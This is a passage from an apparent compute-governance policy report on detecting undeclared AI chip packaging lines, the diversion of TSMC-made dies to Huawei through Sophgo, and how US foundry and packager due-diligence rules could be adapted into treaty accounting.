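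All these routes still need processor wafers. A line making 10,000 Blackwell packages a month would need 440 wafers a month from one of very few fabs, and a design without HBM would also need an advanced fab. Industry concentration therefore makes tracking feasible mainly at the fabs, with HBM as a second check where the design uses it, and gives much weaker protection at the packaging stage.

The likelihood of a secret line depends on the country. China looks well able to build a line of this size if the wafers are available, since one government has authority over its fabs, packagers and growing memory industry. A country without an experienced packaging industry would find it much harder to build one unnoticed, because its government would have to import the machines and probably hire many of the staff from abroad.

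### Following the machines and materials

*AI Expansion*, an analysis by SemiAnalysis, identifies 28 companies that supply CoWoS and HBM production. Inspectors could ask such companies for the serial number, buyer and location of each bonder (a machine that places dies and memory) and each processor tester. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes tracking critical equipment. For packaging, this would have to cover individual machines, because one or two extra bonders would not be noticeable in sales statistics for an industry that is doubling its capacity.

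New orders for packaging equipment should give inspectors some warning. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reports that the equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, so inspectors who saw an order could ask where the machine was going long before it was running. Machines sold before the agreement are a bigger gap, so inspectors would need to list them and physically check them.

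Service records can show where a machine ended up. The American Enterprise Institute says the older lithography machines in China need specialised maintenance about every six months, which the manufacturer often does on site. Bonders and testers also need parts, calibration and software. If a manufacturer's engineers visit an address that isn't on the declared list, inspectors should ask why. A government could avoid these visits by training its own technicians and making spare parts, but this would take time and might make the line less reliable.

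Inside a declared plant, the placement counters on the bonding machines could help inspectors detect undeclared packaging. Each Blackwell interposer wafer requires 160 placements, 32 for dies and 128 for memory. If a plant declared 1,000 interposer wafers in a month, its counters should show about 160,000 placements, plus a small number for repairs and trials. An extra 100,000 placements would be enough for 625 undeclared wafers. Inspectors would have to read the counters themselves and make sure nobody could reset them.

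Substrate orders, like HBM deliveries, can point to an undeclared packaging house. An unfamiliar buyer would be easier to notice while supplies are short. I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* reports that Nvidia secured substrates in advance, along with T-glass, a special glass cloth used to make them. This clue would disappear if designers moved to CoWoP, which does away with the package substrate.

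The packaging shortage makes unused capacity suspicious too. Wang (2026), in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*, reports that TSMC's chief executive was still describing a severe shortage in July 2026. A packager that had suitable machines but reported little work would be giving up a lot of money, so inspectors should check what the machines were doing. Unused capacity will become less informative if supply catches up with demand.

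### Looking for the building

Satellite images work well for finding large plants, and builders also leave public records. For example, 芯德科技's *建设项目环境影响报告表* (2025) is an environmental report of more than 200 pages on the first phase of an AI packaging plant in Nanjing. Inspectors could compare permits and construction sites with the list of declared plants, although a government could exempt a secret plant from publishing anything.

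A small line would be much harder to see. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that detects data centres in satellite images. It found every one in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. They explain that large data centres have distinctive cooling towers, while those of about one megawatt use the same sort of chillers as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A packaging line using 1 to 4 megawatts would probably blend in for the same reason, although the program wasn't looking for packaging plants. The line would also be hard to pick out in electricity records, because many ordinary businesses use that much power.

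Wastewater might reveal more, because bumping and some interposer work involve metal plating. Amkor's Arizona plans include treating industrial wastewater before it leaves the site. Unusual metals in the sewers near a supposed warehouse would be a good reason to visit it. They would be much weaker evidence near an electronics factory, where plating is common, so a careful cheat would put the packaging line there.

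Former colleagues may notice when experienced packaging engineers change jobs, because the industry is closely connected. For example, Huajin Securities' *盛合晶微（688820.SH）新股覆盖研究* (2026) reports that SMIC and JCET jointly founded the company that became SJ Semiconductor, whose senior managers include people who previously worked at SMIC, Amkor and TSMC. A secret plant would probably recruit from the same network of people. Inspectors could interview engineers who leave declared plants, and offer protection and rewards to people who report undeclared work.

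The chance of a report depends heavily on how safe staff feel. If a line has $n$ workers and each independently has a probability $q$ of reporting it in a year, the chance of at least one report is

$$P = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

With 150 workers, this is 78 per cent if $q$ is 1 per cent, but only 14 per cent if $q$ is 0.1 per cent. A government could lower it further by choosing loyal staff and telling most of them that the chips were for an approved product. Koopmanschap and Barten also note that smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces.

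### Taking chips apart

If an undeclared accelerator turns up in a data centre or on the black market, inspectors can work backwards from it. The fuse codes may identify the wafer, and the markings on the memory and substrate may identify the suppliers. If the declared records list the accelerator's dies as having failed at sort, or omit the wafer, inspectors know which fab or sort house to visit.

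Inspectors can also use an X-ray or a cut section to see how a package was built. Standard CoWoS has a large silicon interposer, while Intel's EMIB has small silicon bridges set into the substrate. TrendForce also describes ASE's FOCoS, which connects the chips through three to twelve thin wiring layers, and SPIL's FOEB, which puts silicon bridges inside such layers. These differences could narrow the search to a few plants. Solder composition, moulding material and contact spacing might narrow it further if the inspectorate had reference samples from every declared line.

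Inspectors would first need to find a chip to examine. Even if its package matched a declared plant's process, that plant might not have made it, because former employees could have copied the process elsewhere. A package that matched no known line would be strong evidence of an undeclared line, but wouldn't show where that line was.

These clues are of little use unless inspectors can enter undeclared buildings. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include challenge inspections, in which inspectors demand access to a suspected site. These inspections would have to cover ordinary packaging plants and warehouses as well as data centres. Inspectors would also need to get in quickly, because a crew could remove one or two bonders and a few trays of dies much faster than it could empty a fab.

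## What the TSMC dies that reached Huawei show

In 2023 and 2024, TSMC made wafers for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Dies of the same design turned up in Huawei's AI processors, although US export rules barred Huawei from buying them. This is the largest known diversion of AI dies, and nothing suggests that any wafer was missing from TSMC's records. The case is a useful test of the accounting method because the wafer count may have been correct even though the dies were diverted.

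### From the orders to the investigation

Huawei used to be a TSMC customer. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Huawei planned to have TSMC make an AI accelerator in 2020 on its 7-nanometre process, then among the most advanced. US trade restrictions stopped this because they covered goods made with US technology, which included the machines in TSMC's Taiwanese fabs. TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020.

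Sophgo was not under the same restrictions. It is affiliated with Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency mining equipment. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) estimate in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that Sophgo ordered about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers for Huawei. John Moolenaar (2026), chair of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to the US Commerce Department that Sophgo ordered the wafers as if for its own products and then diverted them.

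Sophgo denies this. It said it had never had any business relationship with Huawei and had sent TSMC a detailed investigation report to prove it (Taipei Times, 2024).

The diversion came to light in October 2024, when TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found a TSMC-made die in Huawei's Ascend 910B. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo and told the US and Taiwanese authorities that a customer's chip might have reached a restricted company. Li's *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns* says TSMC made the report after receiving a suspicious order for something that resembled the Huawei processor. In November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China AI chips made on 7-nanometre or newer processes. In January 2025 the department put Sophgo on the same restricted list as Huawei and issued new rules for foundries and packagers.

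TSMC then came under investigation. Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025), a reprinted Reuters story, explains that the law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, so a $1 billion fine fits the $500 million estimate. Actual fines can be much lower. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate settled for $300 million after shipping over $1.1 billion of drives to Huawei. At the same ratio of fine to sales, TSMC would pay about $140 million.

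Patel and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that TSMC "is being fined $1 billion", which was premature. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC lists a patent dispute as its only material legal proceeding and says it is still cooperating with the authorities' requests for information. Moolenaar still called the penalty "potential" in August 2026. He and Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, also worry that foundries may no longer consider themselves bound by the January 2025 rules. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* (Morales, 2026) describes a further tightening in November.

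### How many dies Huawei got

| Who made the estimate | Dies | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | More than 2 million | Unnamed government officials |
| Patel and colleagues | 2.9 million | SemiAnalysis's own figures, with wafers worth about $500 million |
| Lennart Heim of the research institute RAND | Nearly 3 million | Chips TSMC made that matched the design Sophgo ordered |

The two higher figures are close, but they may share sources. The gap between them and the CSIS figure could reflect only different assumptions about yield. The Ascend 910B's die measures about 666 square millimetres, and CSIS estimates that a wafer holds roughly 80 of them. If a wafer cost $10,000 (an assumed price), $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers with 4 million die positions. That would give 2.9 million good dies at a yield of 73 per cent and 2 million at 50 per cent. CSIS says that only about 41.5 per cent of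 Nvidia's dies were free of defects when it moved to the same TSMC process in 2020. That yield would give 1.7 million good dies. TSMC's wafer records and sort results would give the actual number, but they are not public.

The first outside estimates were much further off. In October 2024 Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei had obtained thousands of wafers through Sophgo and other Chinese design firms, which they considered a small number compared with the tens of thousands that SMIC had made for it. Yet 2.9 million dies would need more than 36,000 wafers even if every die worked. By April 2025 Patel's firm believed that TSMC had made the dies in the vast majority of 910Bs and 910Cs. Its evidence included the processors that the US government, TechInsights and others had acquired, all of which contained TSMC dies. The firm did not say how many processors they had examined. If they had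 examined ten, chosen at random, they could be 95 per cent confident that at least 74 per cent of all the processors used TSMC dies. An inspectorate that received TSMC's daily dispatch records would have known the number of wafers from the start, but not who they were for.

The TSMC dies mattered a great deal to Huawei because SMIC could not have replaced them quickly. CSIS reported in 2025 that SMIC was running about 20,000 wafers a month on its 7-nanometre process and that only about 16 of the 80 dies on an Ascend wafer were fully functional. SMIC also had to make phone chips, but even if it had used all of this capacity for Ascend dies, it would have needed about six months to produce 2 million good ones and nine months to produce 2.9 million.

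Patel and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that Huawei had shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. The 910C uses two dies and the 910B one, so the 2025 processors alone needed about 1.46 million dies, not counting any lost in packaging. SMIC made some of the dies, but Patel and colleagues concluded that Huawei's output would have been much lower without its stock of TSMC dies, which they called a "die bank". They expected the stock to run out within nine months. Huawei could therefore keep building processors from TSMC dies long after TSMC had stopped supplying them.

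Industry sources told CSIS that about 75 per cent of 910Cs survived packaging. Two million dies would then yield 750,000 working 910Cs. CSIS estimates that each has roughly 60 per cent of an H100's performance when running AI models, so together they would match about 450,000 H100s at that work. This is 90 times the loosest detection goal considered earlier, a loss of 5,000 H100s a year. The 910C is worse at training, and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reportedly found it unattractive for that purpose.

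The design of Huawei's next processor reflects the loss of TSMC as a supplier. Epoch AI notes that the Ascend 950 uses two dies of about 400 square millimetres each instead of two of about 665, probably because smaller dies are easier for SMIC to make without defects.

### What is known of the route

The dies probably left TSMC without memory attached. Moolenaar's letter refers to exports of "unpackaged advanced dies", while Patel and colleagues describe purchases of wafers and a store of dies. CSIS's figure for packaging losses also implies that the dies were joined to HBM after Huawei obtained them. This probably happened in China. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* cites reports that TSMC later halted shipments of orders packaged in Chinese facilities, which is consistent with the dies having been packaged there but doesn't prove it.

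Much of the dies' route to Huawei is not public, including whether they left TSMC as whole wafers or already cut, who tested them, which company collected them, where they were stored and who packaged them. It is also not known exactly what Sophgo told TSMC about the chip. Reuters could not determine how the die ended up in Huawei's product, but according to CSIS, an unnamed Taiwanese official acknowledged to the *New York Times* that the chips "ended up in the hands of Huawei".

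The shipments may not have looked unusual. Before thinning, 2.9 million dies of this size weigh about 3.5 tonnes, and TSMC would have sent them in many batches among its ordinary deliveries. TSMC says its place in the supply chain limits what it can see of who ends up using its chips and for what.

### A true count with a false description

Suppose TSMC shipped 50,000 wafers and Sophgo's contractor received 50,000. The shipper-receiver difference would be zero. If the contractor then recorded every reject and every package, its account would balance too. An inspector could have attended each count and checked each seal without finding anything wrong.

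If Moolenaar's account is right, the false entries were those for the chip's purpose and its real owner. Reconciliation relies on independent records, but the description of a chip usually comes from the customer. The fab copies it from the order, the freight company copies it from the fab, and the packager may copy it again. Four matching descriptions could therefore all rest on one false statement.

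Huawei's suppliers seem to have used the same weakness to obtain chipmaking machines. Sources told CSIS that two Chinese firms, SiEn and Pensun, bought US equipment after saying they would use it only for chips less advanced than 14 nanometres and denying any affiliation with Huawei. The machines later went to SMIC's 7-nanometre fab. The Information, quoted by CSIS, reported that smugglers of Nvidia servers have also copied serial numbers from servers already in China onto other machines before an inspection. In both cases, a count of the machines could have been correct despite the deception.

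### Which check would have exposed it, and when

The earliest opportunity to catch the order came before TSMC made the first wafer, because a foundry needs the customer's layout to make the masks that print the circuits. Heim argues that the design was for AI applications and that TSMC should therefore not have made it for a company headquartered in China. TSMC replies in its annual report that export rules often depend on performance, which a foundry may be unable to verify independently. That is reasonable for a chip's exact speed, which also depends on how the customer packages and runs it, but less convincing for a die of 666 square millimetres with connections for HBM. TSMC may also still have had Huawei's 2020 design for comparison, and Li's account suggests that TSMC could recognise a resemblance once it looked for one.

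A treaty inspectorate could make this comparison routine. It would keep a register of AI die designs and check each new layout for copies. It would also look for large blocks of matrix-multiplication circuits, because a customer could rearrange a known design. It should also take dies from finished wafers and photograph their circuits, in case the fab had printed something other than the layout on file. These checks would have revealed the chip's purpose but not its owner. The purpose matters more for a treaty that tracks every AI chip, since the inspectorate would then follow the dies to a declared data centre whoever had ordered them.

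A declaration by the packager could have exposed the diversion within weeks or months of the first delivery. If the packager had reported building Ascend 910Bs from wafers numbered to Sophgo's order, its report would have contradicted Sophgo's description. However, a packager working for Huawei would have had good reason to repeat it. The inspectorate would have done better to let TSMC ship only to sites that kept accounts, and then to inspect what those sites were building.

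Those accounts would also have shown a growing stock of unused dies. By Patel and colleagues' figures, the Ascends shipped in 2024 contained fewer than 800,000 dies, since most were 910Bs. Even allowing for packaging losses and processors built earlier, well over a million of the 2.9 million dies were probably still in stock at the end of the year. Companies keep spare dies, but Sophgo would have had to explain why it had bought so many for products it wasn't making.

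The memory makers' records would have helped less, and later. At four stacks per die, 2.9 million dies need 11.6 million HBM stacks, close to the 13 million that China is thought to have bought. But Samsung delivered seven million of those in December 2024, after the teardown. The other 4.4 million stacks it delivered directly were enough for about 1.1 million dies. Inspectors could have concluded that somebody in China was building many accelerators, but not that TSMC had made the dies, because SMIC was making them as well. CSIS also thinks that Huawei may have bought some of its HBM through shell companies, so the memory makers' records might also have listed the wrong buyer.

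Tracing a finished product back to its maker exposed the diversion, but only after Huawei had obtained a very large number of dies. It helped that Huawei sold the 910B commercially, so outsiders could get one to examine. If inspectors had been able to match the fuse code in one Ascend die to TSMC's records, they could have found Sophgo's order the same day.

### When the state owns the fab

In this case, a customer evaded one country's export rules through a foreign fab. Nobody was keeping treaty accounts, so the case doesn't show that such accounts would fail. TSMC had records that the customer couldn't alter and, once it learned of the problem, reasons to cooperate with investigators.

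The prospect of a fine gave it one such reason. The simple deterrence model used earlier implies that a $1 billion fine would deter a knowing violation if the chance of being caught were above one in three. This assumes that TSMC would gain the whole $500 million, which is an overestimate because its profit would be lower. At Seagate's ratio, the chance of being caught would have to be nearly 80 per cent. Neither figure applies to a government that orders its own fab to cheat and can reimburse it for any fine.

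Such a government could also defeat the checks that might have caught Sophgo. It could show inspectors a harmless layout and print a different one, or instruct the packager and the memory maker to use the same false description. Inspectors could expose the substitution by photographing dies from finished wafers, if they chose the wafers themselves. But Sophgo needed a false description to persuade TSMC to make the wafers, whereas a state with its own fab might just have them made and leave them out of the accounts.

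There may be other cases like Sophgo's. Moolenaar writes that TSMC has cut ties with other firms over similar concerns. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei has used shell companies to have network switch chips made at TSMC, and that it has had a data-centre processor made there on the newer 5-nanometre process. They had earlier mentioned a rumour, which they could not verify, that Huawei was still receiving wafers through another firm. The known case was discovered because somebody opened a processor and recognised the die, so it is weak evidence of how many diversions have gone unnoticed.

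## How US export rules make foundries and packagers vouch for chips

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department responded to the Sophgo case with a rule that makes foundries and packagers vouch for the chips they handle. Its Bureau of Industry and Security set out the rule in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The rule is the closest existing practice to the accounts a treaty would need, because it places legal duties on companies that handle chips before and after they leave the fab.

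### Controlled until someone shows otherwise

US rules require a licence to export powerful data-centre chips to certain countries. They rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits in each number}$$

A chip falls into the strictest category if its TPP is at least 4,800, equivalent to 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls into it if its TPP divided by its die area in square millimetres is at least 5.92.

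A foundry can't easily apply this test. The customer's contract may forbid the foundry to study the layout, and BIS accepts that performance is hard to judge from a layout. Under earlier guidance, foundries were supposed to be suspicious of any product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits, and that a customer could order a die just under the threshold and pay an OSAT to build it into a more powerful product.

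The 2025 rule therefore reversed the burden of proof. A foundry or packager that wants to export a logic die made on a 16/14-nanometre or finer process must presume that it is a controlled AI chip for data centres. Unless the company can overcome that presumption, it needs a licence. In January 2025, this requirement applied to every destination. BIS relied on the process and the transistor count because companies can check both. The foundry knows which process it used, and the foundry and packager can work out the transistor count together.

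The presumption applies only to foundries and packagers. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it matters mainly when a foundry sends chips from its fab to a designer or an OSAT.

### Three ways out

A company can overcome the presumption with an attestation (a formal, binding statement) from the designer, foundry or packager.

The designer attests to the chip's performance, and the foundry may rely on this if the designer counts as approved or authorised under BIS rules. The original list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple. BIS has not yet vetted authorised designers, but they must have their headquarters in Taiwan or a listed partner country, have no ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo, and agree to supply the foundry with information for BIS.

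A designer's authorised status was meant to be temporary. From 13 April 2026, a designer would have kept it only if it had applied for approval, and then only for 180 days. Days before the deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026, partly because the bureau needed more time to process applications.

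A foundry that packages the die itself, outside China and the other embargoed countries, can attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The text gives no higher limit for 2028, so read literally, the limit would drop back to 30 billion for that year, which is presumably a drafting mistake.

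An approved packaging and test company (OSAT) can attest to the same thing, under the same limits. The original list of approved OSATs had 24 companies, including Amkor, ASE, Samsung and TSMC. Companies with a parent in China can't be approved, because BIS thinks they could come under pressure to give foundries false information.

BIS chose the first members of both lists itself, after checking public and government information. Later applicants must disclose their owners, joint ventures and military ties, and agree to on-site reviews by US officials. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) notes that there is no equivalent list of approved fabs. The rule accepts a foundry's word about its own packaging because the foundry can see the finished product, but this means one company vouches for both the fabrication and the packaging.

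Foundries also file quarterly reports on authorised designers. Each report lists the designer, its controlled or presumed-controlled products, and the quantity sold. It comes with a form of 21 questions about the customer, such as whether it lacks a website, whether the order is too big for a company of its size, and whether it is paying more than the market price. The foundry has to investigate any "yes" answer before going ahead.

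### One chip through the test

Suppose that a designer in Singapore, neither approved nor authorised, orders a data-centre chip with a die of 300 square millimetres. The rule estimates the number of transistors by multiplying the die's area by the greatest density that the process allows. At an assumed 90 million transistors per square millimetre, the die has

$$300 \times 90 \text{ million} = 27 \text{ billion}$$

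The foundry can't rely on this designer's own statement. But if TSMC packages the die in Taiwan, or Amkor packages it at an approved plant, that company can attest that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors, and under the January 2025 terms the chip then needs no licence. If the designer asks for two dies in each package, the count is 54 billion and the presumption still applies. The wafers are identical in both cases, so the foundry can't know which product it is helping to make unless someone tells it.

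The table applies the same terms to some other packages, using the same density.

| Package | Transistors | 2026 | 2027 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 300 mm² die with HBM | 27 billion | Cleared | Cleared | Cleared |
| One 370 mm² die with HBM | 33.3 billion | Presumed controlled | Presumed controlled | Presumed controlled |
| One 370 mm² die without HBM | 33.3 billion | Presumed controlled | Cleared | Cleared |
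| One 420 mm² die without HBM | 37.8 billion | Presumed controlled | Presumed controlled | Cleared |
| Two 300 mm² dies with HBM | 54 billion | Presumed controlled | Presumed controlled | Presumed controlled |

The area method usually overestimates the transistor count, because real designs don't fill the whole die at maximum density. In borderline cases, a company may count transistors from the layout file instead. If the 370 mm² die were only 80 per cent as dense as the process allows, it would have 26.6 billion transistors and pass even with HBM.

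The transistor count is only a rough guide to performance. Suppose the 300 mm² chip performs 120 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is 1,920, and dividing by the area gives 6.4, so it exceeds both of the lower limits. An approved designer would have to declare this chip as controlled, but a packager could lift the presumption by truthfully attesting that it has 27 billion transistors. The chip would still be legally controlled if anyone measured its performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers a chip under the transistor limit very unlikely to be an advanced AI chip.

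That may be good enough for an export rule, but a treaty would need to count such chips too. An H100 performs nearly 1,000 trillion of these operations a second, so about 130 of the smaller chips would match the limit of 16 H100-equivalents in Scher and colleagues' draft. By the approximation used earlier, a wafer holds 197 dies of this size. If 150 of them work, one wafer would exceed the limit.

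The test works much better on the die that reached Huawei. At the same density, that die, at 666 square millimetres, would hold about 60 billion transistors, so neither TSMC nor an approved packager could honestly have cleared it.

### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents most of the US chip industry, sent BIS its comments on 14 March 2025. Its most important objection is that, if the designer is neither approved nor authorised, the foundry needs the OSAT's attestation before shipping the wafers. At that point the OSAT has not received the wafers, let alone packaged them, so it can only describe what it plans to do, and it needs technical details from the foundry even for that.

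Having an OSAT attest before packaging is a real flaw, because it might attest to one die per package and later build packages with two. The OSAT faces the same presumption when it exports the finished product, but by then it is vouching for its own work. It can count the dies in a package and measure their area without help, but if it takes the transistor density from the foundry, its attestation is only partly independent. The association proposed dropping the attestation for shipments to approved OSATs. A treaty should instead keep the advance attestation and require a second one after packaging.

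The association also objected that only the company packaging a chip can validate its transistor count, yet the rule lets companies that only test chips join the approved list. This is a fair criticism of the attestation, but a treaty would still need to approve test houses because they decide which dies count as rejects.

Several of its other requests were for exemptions:

- chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors
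- test chips that a foundry makes to check its own processes
- multi-project wafers, on which several customers share the cost of making prototypes
- dummy transistors, which do no computing but help the fab to process the wafer evenly.

The association argues that multi-project wafers pose no security concern because each design yields only a few hundred dies with few transistors. It suggested that if BIS still wanted some control, the agency could exempt up to 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per customer in each production run from the requirement to use an approved OSAT. A treaty couldn't accept an exemption based on quantity alone. If the 600 dies were as large as an H100's and 70 per cent worked, the customer would have 420 good ones, 26 times the draft treaty's limit. An exemption for small dies would be much safer, provided inspectors had seen the layout.

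Finally, the association wanted approval of a company to cover all its subsidiaries. Failing that, it asked BIS to accept a parent company's attestation for a packaging site in an embargoed country. This would make compliance easier, but a head office would be vouching for packages built in another country without having seen the work. A treaty should approve individual sites, for the same reason that accounts work better by building than by company.

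### Did the checks still apply?

The rule depended on a worldwide licence requirement from a separate measure, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in the same week. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. A foundry could therefore argue that it no longer needed a licence to send a die to most countries, even though it still had to presume the die was controlled.

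BIS cleared up part of the confusion a year later. Its guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed a licence requirement dating from 2023, which covers companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country wherever they operate (Wise, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements*). The guidance did not settle what foundries had to do for other customers. *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (Taipei Times, 2026) reports that in June a Republican and a Democratic senator urged the administration to stop contract chipmakers from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries.

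On 6 August Moolenaar, writing for the House Select Committee on China, asked BIS to state that the foundry rule remained in force. He worried that foundries might send unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without making the required checks. He asked BIS either to issue guidance, or to formally repeal the AI Diffusion Rule and write a separate worldwide licence requirement for foundries and packagers. He also asked whether BIS had found any diversion caused by companies ignoring the rule.

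To Moolenaar's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had kept following the rule. If he is right, the doubt did little harm, perhaps because TSMC was already under investigation and had good reason to be careful. But for about 18 months, one of the main controls on advanced dies depended partly on the foundries' caution. A treaty should put the duty to keep accounts in its main text, so that a change to another measure can't undermine it.

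### The change of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept the presumption but amended it. Its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and its worldwide licence requirement. It also gives designers fewer ways to escape the presumption if they are in places where exports of AI chips need a licence. These places now include Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, as well as the countries of concern on older US lists.

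Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorised, and that it depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. These designers could never vouch for their own chips, and now they also lose the option of having the foundry or an approved OSAT do so. The imaginary Singapore designer would now need a licence to bring even its single 27-billion-transistor die to Singapore. It could apply to join the approved list, but a Chinese-owned company in Singapore could not.

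이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, describes the approved-OSAT route as a fast track for orders from designers in third countries. The report says the US closed it to stop Chinese companies from getting advanced chips through shell companies in those countries, and warns that Samsung's foundry and Korean packagers could lose business. The controls could also affect many chips not used for AI, since 16/14-nanometre processes are about a decade old. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, notes that the new controls threaten chips for phones, televisions and cars.

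Within a day, TSMC ordered a halt to affected work at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtains a US licence, according to two unnamed people cited in a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). It will generally let the affected Chinese designers use only its older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, and only for chips without HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC told Reuters that it would comply with the new rules but declined to comment on rumours.

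TSMC's instructions also call for closer checks on customers' locations, parent companies, major shareholders, packagers and shipping routes, including for orders placed through subsidiaries or intermediaries elsewhere. The checks on packagers and routes come closest to a chain of custody because they cover where the wafers go next. They would have been useful in the Sophgo case. But approving a route before shipping does not let a foundry confirm how many wafers arrived.

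A separate source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November. Reuters could not verify how those orders worked. They may have been legal, since the 2025 rule allowed a Chinese designer's chip if TSMC or an approved OSAT packaged it and vouched for a low enough transistor count.

The US government therefore no longer accepts packagers' statements about the customers it trusts least. This is sensible for an export rule meant to keep chips from those customers. It would not work in a treaty between the United States and China, because many Chinese customers would be lawful buyers of declared chips. The treaty would have to make packagers' statements easier to check.

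### No one has to match wafers with packages

The 2025 rule requires companies to establish what a chip is and who ordered it, but not to record where every die went, as a chain of custody would. The two purposes CSIS identifies in the rule are to classify exported chips correctly and to give the government direct oversight of designers and OSATs, and they do not include counting chips.

The foundry provisions do not require anyone to match the wafers a fab sent with the packages an OSAT built. The OSAT does not have to report how many wafers it received, how many dies it rejected or what it did with the rejects. The attestation describes one finished package and does not state how many were built. If a worker at an approved OSAT stole a tray of good dies, every attestation would still be true.

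The quarterly reports give quantities only for chips that the foundry sold to authorised designers. A foundry doesn't have to report sales to approved designers, such as Nvidia and AMD, or to designers that relied on an attestation by the foundry or an OSAT. Under the original rule, TSMC would have filed no quantity for the Singapore chip.

The reports are also slow. A foundry has 30 days after the end of each quarter to file, so a wafer shipped on 1 May might not appear until the end of August.

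BIS already requires this kind of matching for some exports of HBM. Doing the same for dies would also test the attestations. Suppose TSMC sends an OSAT 1,000 wafers of the 300 mm² die, with 150 good dies on each. If the OSAT puts one die in each package, as it attested, it should build nearly 150,000 packages. If it puts in two, it can build only 75,000. An inspector could calculate

$$\text{dies per package} \approx \frac{\text{good dies used}}{\text{packages built}}$$

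With 74,000 packages, there are about 2.03 dies per package, so each package has roughly 54 billion transistors and the attestation is false. The OSAT could report 148,000 packages instead, but its customers' receipts would show only 74,000.

### What a treaty could borrow

The presumption is worth copying. Inspectors would treat every logic die made on an advanced process as an AI die until they had examined its layout. Mistaking a phone chip for an AI chip would create some unnecessary paperwork, but the opposite presumption could leave thousands of accelerators uncounted. To keep the work manageable, the inspectorate could exempt later wafers of a cleared design from full accounting and spot-check them occasionally.

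| Part of the US rules | How a treaty could use it | What it would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Approved OSAT list | Fabs may ship only to listed sites | Listing by building, with accounts and inspections at each |
| Packager's attestation | A statement of the planned package before wafers leave the fab | A second statement with wafers received, dies used, rejects and packages built |
| Quarterly reports | A regular summary for each designer and product | Daily dispatches and receipts, covering every designer |
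| Customer questions | A check on who owns the order | Independent evidence of the buyer and the data centre |
| On-site reviews | Consent to visits as a condition of approval | International inspectors, random visits and retests of rejects |

The attestation should also list the wafer numbers, because an OSAT that vouches only for a design is making a general promise. If it vouches for 25 numbered wafers, an inspector can test the claim by opening a package and reading the fuse codes. A false statement would then be traceable to a particular shipment and to the people who signed for it.

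These additions would cost far more than the present rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that its changes to two licence exceptions would produce 1,704 extra submissions and 385 hours of work, or about 14 minutes per submission. Retesting and inspections would take much more labour, and existing export rules provide no basis for estimating their cost.

A treaty would have to drop the US rule that keeps any company with a Chinese parent off both approved lists, because SMIC and the packagers that serve Huawei are among the sites where inspectors would most need accounts. The treaty's own list would have to admit these companies on the same terms as TSMC and Amkor, and remove any site that refused an inspection or could not explain a shortage.
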